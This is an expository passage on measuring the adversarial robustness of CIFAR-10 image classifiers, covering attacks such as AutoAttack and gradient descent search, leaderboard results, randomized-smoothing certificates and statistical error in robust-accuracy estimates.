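The wrong region now has nine parts, one for each wrong class, and the distance to error is the distance to the nearest part. That part may not belong to the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score. Suppose the scores are linear in the input. The runner-up scores 1 below the correct class, and moving the input closes this gap by at most 1 per unit of distance, so its nearest error is at distance 1. Another class scores 2 below the correct class, but its gap can close by 10 per unit, so its nearest error is at distance 0.2. A search for only the runner-up's errors would find none within 0.5 and would miss the other class's error at 0.2.

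### One success against any number of failures

A single harmful perturbation proves that an image fails the robust test, and anyone can check it by running the network once on x + ρ. A failed search proves nothing, because the ball contains infinitely many other points. Proving that an image passes takes a certificate, an argument that covers the whole ball at once. On any fixed set of test images, therefore,

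certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for the full radius. Accuracy under attack is the share on which the attack found no error. Two attacks give two upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the lower one is always the better estimate.

Sometimes the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are equal or close. Croce and colleagues list an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5. The attack found an error within that radius of every test image, so robust accuracy on the test set is exactly zero. For the rounded digits of Ding and colleagues, the proven lower bound was only 0.65 points below the clean accuracy, which is an upper bound even without an attack. The gap is usually much wider for defended CIFAR-10 networks.

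### Why exact checking is hard

Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether some input to a ReLU network and its output satisfy a given list of linear constraints is NP-complete. Such constraints can express a limit on the largest coordinate of a perturbation, but not a Euclidean ball. Croce and colleagues state that the problem is also hard for Euclidean balls, even for networks with a single layer.

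A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from in the Euclidean case. Take n positive whole numbers a₁ to aₙ and ask whether they split into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. Then consider the score

f(x) = n − (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) + |a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ|

Since |z| equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), this is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2n + 2 neurons. At x = 0, the score is n, so the decision is +1, which we take as the correct label. We set the radius to √n. Within that ball, the sum of the absolute values is at most n, and it equals n only where every coordinate is 1 or −1. Since the last term is never negative, the score can drop to zero only at a point where every coordinate is 1 or −1 and the last term is zero. The signs of such a point split the numbers into two groups with equal sums.

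For the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, the radius is 2, and the perturbation (1, −1, −1, 1) causes an error because 4 + 1 = 3 + 2. For 8, 3, 2 and 1, no perturbation of length 2 causes an error, because 8 exceeds the sum of the others. A fast exact robustness check for every small ReLU network would therefore also solve every splitting problem quickly, and nobody knows a method that does that.

The result concerns the worst case. Some networks are easy to check, and for a linear classifier the distance to error can be computed with a one-line formula. But Croce and colleagues report that exact methods do not scale to large enough models, which leaves attacks and certificates to bound robust accuracy.

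### How an attack searches

Most attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, which Li and colleagues also used. The search starts at the image or at a random point in the ball and takes steps of fixed length along the gradient of the loss. Whenever the perturbation ρ becomes longer than 0.5, the search multiplies it by 0.5/‖ρ‖, which brings the point back to the surface of the ball. The search ends when the classifier's decision is wrong or the step limit is reached.

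The search can make a classifier look more robust than it is, because it depends on the slope of the score, while robust accuracy depends only on the decisions. In the four-point example from the beginning, the score f(x) = x has a robust accuracy of 2/4 at δ = 0.5. Replacing the score with its sign changes no decisions, so robust accuracy is still 2/4, but the score is now flat on both sides of zero. A gradient search that starts at the point 0.3 has no slope to follow and stays there. It misses the errors at and below zero, so the measured accuracy is 3/4.

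Random starting points would help in this example. The ball around 0.3 runs from −0.2 to 0.8, so a random start lands on an error 20% of the time. With 30 starts, the probability that at least one lands on an error is 99.9%. But in 3,072 dimensions, random points can miss the errors almost every time, as they did for the Gaussian clusters.

Very large scores cause a similar failure. For the loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), the gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))). When y f(x) = 1, this factor is 0.27. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the factor becomes 1/(1 + e¹⁰⁰⁰), which a computer rounds to zero, so the search stops.

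### AutoAttack

To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues test every network with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a row without any settings to tune:

- A version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
- The same search with a loss made of a ratio of score differences, so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect.
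- FAB, which aims at one wrong class after another and looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches it.
- Square Attack, which never uses gradients and only observes the network's outputs.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, so accuracy can never rise from one attack to the next. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 test images, with attacks that change each coordinate by at most 8/255. The network classified 46 correctly before any attack. A simple projected gradient attack left 29 correct, or 58%. The first part of AutoAttack left 27, and the second left 26, or 52%.

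The leaderboard excludes defences that have zero gradients, make random choices while classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Such defences often block the search for errors without removing the errors. Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard and say they would lift them if a reliable standard test became available.

If a network passes these rules but Square Attack does better than the attacks in AutoAttack that have full access to the network, the gradients are probably misleading, and the network needs an attack designed for it. Attacks with full access have more information than Square Attack, so they should do at least as well.

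### Accuracies that fell

Several defences have lost much of their apparent robustness under stronger attacks. In the mildest of these cases, taken from the RobustBench records, AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of a network by Rice and colleagues at 8/255 from a published 58% to 53.42%. A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from late 2020 lists four proposed defences with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies below 2% under AutoAttack.

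AutoAttack can be too weak. One defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the score jump as the input changes. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. This was the warning sign described above, so Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and the accuracy fell to 7.40%.

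A more recent case, MeanSparse (2024), affected the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse modifies a network that has already had adversarial training. It replaces features inside the network that are close to their average value with that average, so that small changes to the input have less effect. This also flattens the score, which removes some of the slope that a gradient attack follows. An attack can get around this by substituting a smooth function for the flat step when it computes gradients, while still testing the real network. RobustBench reports the effect on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In both cases, the change to each input coordinate was limited to 8/255.

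| Images | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack alone, the modified networks appeared to gain about two points, but under the adapted attack both scored slightly below the originals. Later attacks lowered the original networks' robust accuracy much less. On CIFAR-100, the best of them lowered it only from 42.67% to 42.66%. This is some evidence that AutoAttack's estimate is close to the true robust accuracy for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but not proof, since all these attacks search in related ways.

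### The Euclidean leaderboard

Bunzel's comparison covers all 20 defended networks on the Euclidean CIFAR-10 track. They average 91.79% clean accuracy and 76.36% accuracy under attack. Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse network first, with 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% under attack, but the 87.28% comes from AutoAttack alone. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, which uses the strongest attack known for each network, lists the same network second, at 84.33%. This three-point drop resembles the two cases above and probably has the same cause. Using the leaderboard's figure for this network lowers the average under attack to 76.21%.

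| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, images from a diffusion model added | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| Large network with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 84.33% |
| Smaller network, images from a diffusion model added | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| Large network, extra photographs added | 95.74% | 82.32% |
| Lowest of the 20 defended networks | 88.02% | 66.09% |
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.00% |

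The first and third networks come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which adds generated images to the training set. For 95.54 − 84.97 = 10.57% of the test images, the best network classifies the image x correctly but is known to misclassify some point within distance 0.5 of it. This is a lower bound on the boundary error, because the attack may have missed errors near other images.

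The late-2020 version of RobustBench listed eight defended networks on this track, the best at 80.53%. The record is now 4.4 points higher, but it dates from 2023, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on the whole leaderboard dates from 2024.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Bunzel's main purpose was to measure how much clean accuracy these networks give up. Compared with ordinary networks of matching design, the 20 defended ones are 3.50 points less accurate on average. Against the best ordinary classifier on record, which reaches 99.50%, the average gap is 7.71 points, and the smallest is 3.76. (One figure caption in *VanillaBench* suggests that some of these networks match the ordinary reference, which its own tables rule out.)

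The figure of 3.50 is approximate because 11 of the 20 networks have no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design. For these, Bunzel used a similar design. For instance, the large networks in the table have 70 layers but are compared with a 40-layer network that has 95.34% accuracy. For the nine networks with an exact match, the average gap is 4.04 points.

Even when a robust network and an ordinary one have the same design, whether the robust one is less accurate depends on how the ordinary one was trained. The third network in the table has the same design as the undefended one and is 0.38 points more accurate. Bunzel takes the reference for this design to be 96.00%, from the paper that introduced it, and the third network is 0.84 points less accurate than that.

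The defended networks are also often trained on more images than the ordinary ones. In the same 2020 paper, one network of the large design was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images and reached 90.90% clean accuracy and 74.50% accuracy under attack. Another network of that design was trained with extra photographs and reached 94.74% and 80.53%. Both accuracies rose, which suggests that the first network had not reached any limit set by the task. A fair estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness would also require training the ordinary network on the extra images, which the matched comparison doesn't do.

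### A certificate from noisy votes

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds. Lower bounds require certificates, and randomized smoothing is the method that provides them for networks of almost any design. Ahmadi and colleagues describe it as a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and note that it scales to large datasets such as ImageNet.

The method starts from any base classifier and builds a new one. To classify x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, asks the base classifier for a decision, and repeats this many times. The class with the most votes is the decision of the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius that such a vote guarantees. For two classes, if the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the decision is the same at every point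 closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

To see why, suppose the input moves from x to x + ρ. The noise is then centred at x + ρ, so the winning class may get a different share of the votes. We want the lowest share it can get over all base classifiers that give it share p at x. The ratio of the noise density centred at x + ρ to the one centred at x increases in the direction of ρ. The worst base classifier therefore votes for the winning class exactly on a half-space on the side away from ρ. Any other region with share p replaces some of this half-space with points further along ρ, where the ratio is higher, so the class would keep more votes after the move.

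For the half-space, only the component along ρ matters, and the share after the move is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖ρ‖/σ )

This exceeds one half when ‖ρ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which gives the formula. Half-spaces were also the extreme case in the isoperimetric bound for Gaussian clusters, where the noise was part of the data and limited every classifier. Here the method adds the noise, and the data can have any distribution.

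Ahmadi and colleagues explain more simply that smoothing works because the noise distributions around x and a nearby point are similar, but this alone gives a weaker certificate. With σ = 0.5, two noise distributions with centres 0.5 apart can differ by up to 38.3 percentage points in the probability they assign to a set, so a share of 88.3% is needed to guarantee the majority at radius 0.5. The half-space argument lowers this to 84.1%, because Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1.

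With ten classes, we can treat the nine incorrect classes as one. If the correct class has more than half the votes, the same formula holds.

### The choice of noise and the number of votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. A small first sample picks the class, and a larger, separate one estimates its share. Suppose all n votes in the second sample go to that class. If its true share were p₀ or less, this would happen with probability at most p₀ⁿ. When p₀ⁿ is below 0.001, we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is above p₀.

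| Noise σ | Share needed for R = 0.5 | Unanimous votes needed | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 301 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 40 | 27.7 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 19 | 55.4 |

More noise lowers the share needed but makes images harder for the base classifier to classify. A grey image with 0.5 in every coordinate has a length of 27.7, so at σ = 0.5 the noise is as long as the image. The noise therefore lowers clean accuracy, and clean accuracy limits certified accuracy.

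Votes are rarely unanimous, and more are needed when they are not. The number of votes also limits the radius we can certify. Even from 100,000 unanimous votes, we can conclude only that p is above about 99.993% at the same confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

At 99.9% confidence per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be false on average, or 0.1 percentage points. We can reduce this small error further with more votes.

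### Which classifier has the certificate

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier. In the four-point example, suppose we change the base classifier f(x) = x to output −1 between 0.31 and 0.32. The point 0.3, with label +1, is then only 0.01 away from inputs that the base classifier gets wrong. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier still assigns +1 to about 71.8% of noisy copies of this point, because few of them land in that interval. The smoothed classifier is therefore certified at this point out to a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.718) ≈ 0.29.

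An attack on the base network and a certificate for its smoothed version therefore bound the robust accuracies of different classifiers, so together they don't bracket either one. The leaderboard can't supply both bounds for a smoothed network, because its rules exclude classifiers that make random choices.

In practice, the smoothed classifier also draws a finite number of votes each time, so two runs on the same image can give different labels when the vote is close. Ahmadi and colleagues give a general procedure for making a randomised robust classifier deterministic while keeping its robustness and certificates. They argue that important decisions need this because the same input should always get the same label.

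### Certificates from a limit on the slope

The Lipschitz bound from the first section gives a certificate for the network itself. At radius 0.5, it requires the two highest scores to differ by more than 0.5 × √2 × L ≈ 0.71L. Checking this gap takes a single run of the network and no sampling, and the certificate holds with certainty.

In a deep network, however, the product of the layers' constants can be a very loose estimate of L. If it overstates the effect of each of 28 layers by only 10%, it overstates L by a factor of 1.1²⁸ ≈ 14, and an image needs a gap between its scores about 14 times as large as necessary to be certified. Designers can avoid much of this looseness by building and training the network so that its true L is known and small, but that restricts which networks they can use. Smoothing works with any base network, but it requires thousands of runs per image and gives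 a weaker kind of guarantee.

Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their ranking, arguing that certified accuracies often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks trained without certification in mind, and that the upper bounds from attacks are typically much tighter. This is reasonable for ranking networks. But without a certificate, the proven lower bound on the best network's robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is zero, no matter how many attacks have failed to bring its measured accuracy below 84.97%.

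### Two errors that behave differently

The 10,000 test images are a sample from a larger population of photographs. If a share p of n independent images is still classified correctly under an attack, the standard error of this share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 84.97% of 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.7 points in each direction. Four times as many images would halve the width of the interval.

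The demonstration with 50 images shows a larger case of the same error. Two parts of AutoAttack left 52% of those images correctly classified, whereas the full AutoAttack left 59.53% of the whole test set correctly classified. A stronger attack can't raise the accuracy on the same images, so the higher figure must come from the choice of images. The standard error for 50 images is about 7 points, which is enough to explain the difference.

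The first two networks on the Euclidean leaderboard differ by 0.64 points, or 64 images. Both were tested on the same images, so the standard error of this difference depends on how many images only one of them classified correctly under attack, which the published totals don't include. If there are 1,000 such images, the standard error is √1000 ≈ 32 images, and the lead is only two standard errors. If there are 200, the standard error is about 14 images, and the lead is more than four standard errors.

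Testing more images does not correct for errors that the attack misses. With the flattened score from the four-point example, a gradient attack on a million random draws gives 75%, with an interval of less than 0.1 points on each side, but the true robust accuracy is 50%. Only a better attack could reveal this gap, and showing that no better attack exists would require a certificate. The interval of 0.7 points around 84.97% therefore describes only how the result of this attack would vary with new images, not how far robust accuracy may lie below that result.

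### What one radius hides

Since robust accuracy never rises with the radius, 84.97% at 0.5 is also an upper bound at every larger radius. At smaller radii, we know from the leaderboard only that robust accuracy is at most the clean accuracy of 95.54%. Likewise, the undefended network's 0.00% at 0.5 does not bound its robust accuracy at smaller radii.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* measures how much the choice of radius matters by comparing five copies of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, each with a different limit on the largest coordinate of the training perturbations. Each copy was attacked at all five limits using 20 steps of projected gradient descent, so the figures are less reliable than AutoAttack's.

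| Limit in training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The ranking at 8/255 is the exact reverse of the ranking by clean accuracy. In every column except 4/255, the best network is the one whose training limit matches the test radius. At 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 is ahead by 0.2 points, which is well within sampling error. The network trained at 1/255 loses only two points of clean accuracy and gains almost 29 points of robust accuracy at 1/255, but it would rank near the bottom of a leaderboard that used only radius 8/255.

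The paper's remedy is a network that takes the perturbation limit as an additional input and adjusts its internal features to it. Its accuracies on the five tests are 93.85%, 87.46%, 80.49%, 66.36% and 45.16%, better than any of the five separate networks except on clean images. Changing the additional input changes the network's decisions, so each setting is a separate classifier, and the five figures don't form the robustness curve of a single one. A user who doesn't know how large an attack will be has to choose one setting, and the relevant robust accuracy is that of the chosen setting.

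Robust accuracy at a radius in one norm is also weak evidence of accuracy under changes that are large in every norm but harmless to a person. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against perturbations of small ℓ∞ norm classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. A defended network can do better than an undefended one on other corruptions. Averaged over many kinds, including blur and noise, the ℓ2 leaderboard network trained with extra photographs got 88.23%, against 73.46% for the undefended one. Both tests add corruptions without looking for the worst one, so they measure something closer to random-perturbation accuracy than to robust accuracy.
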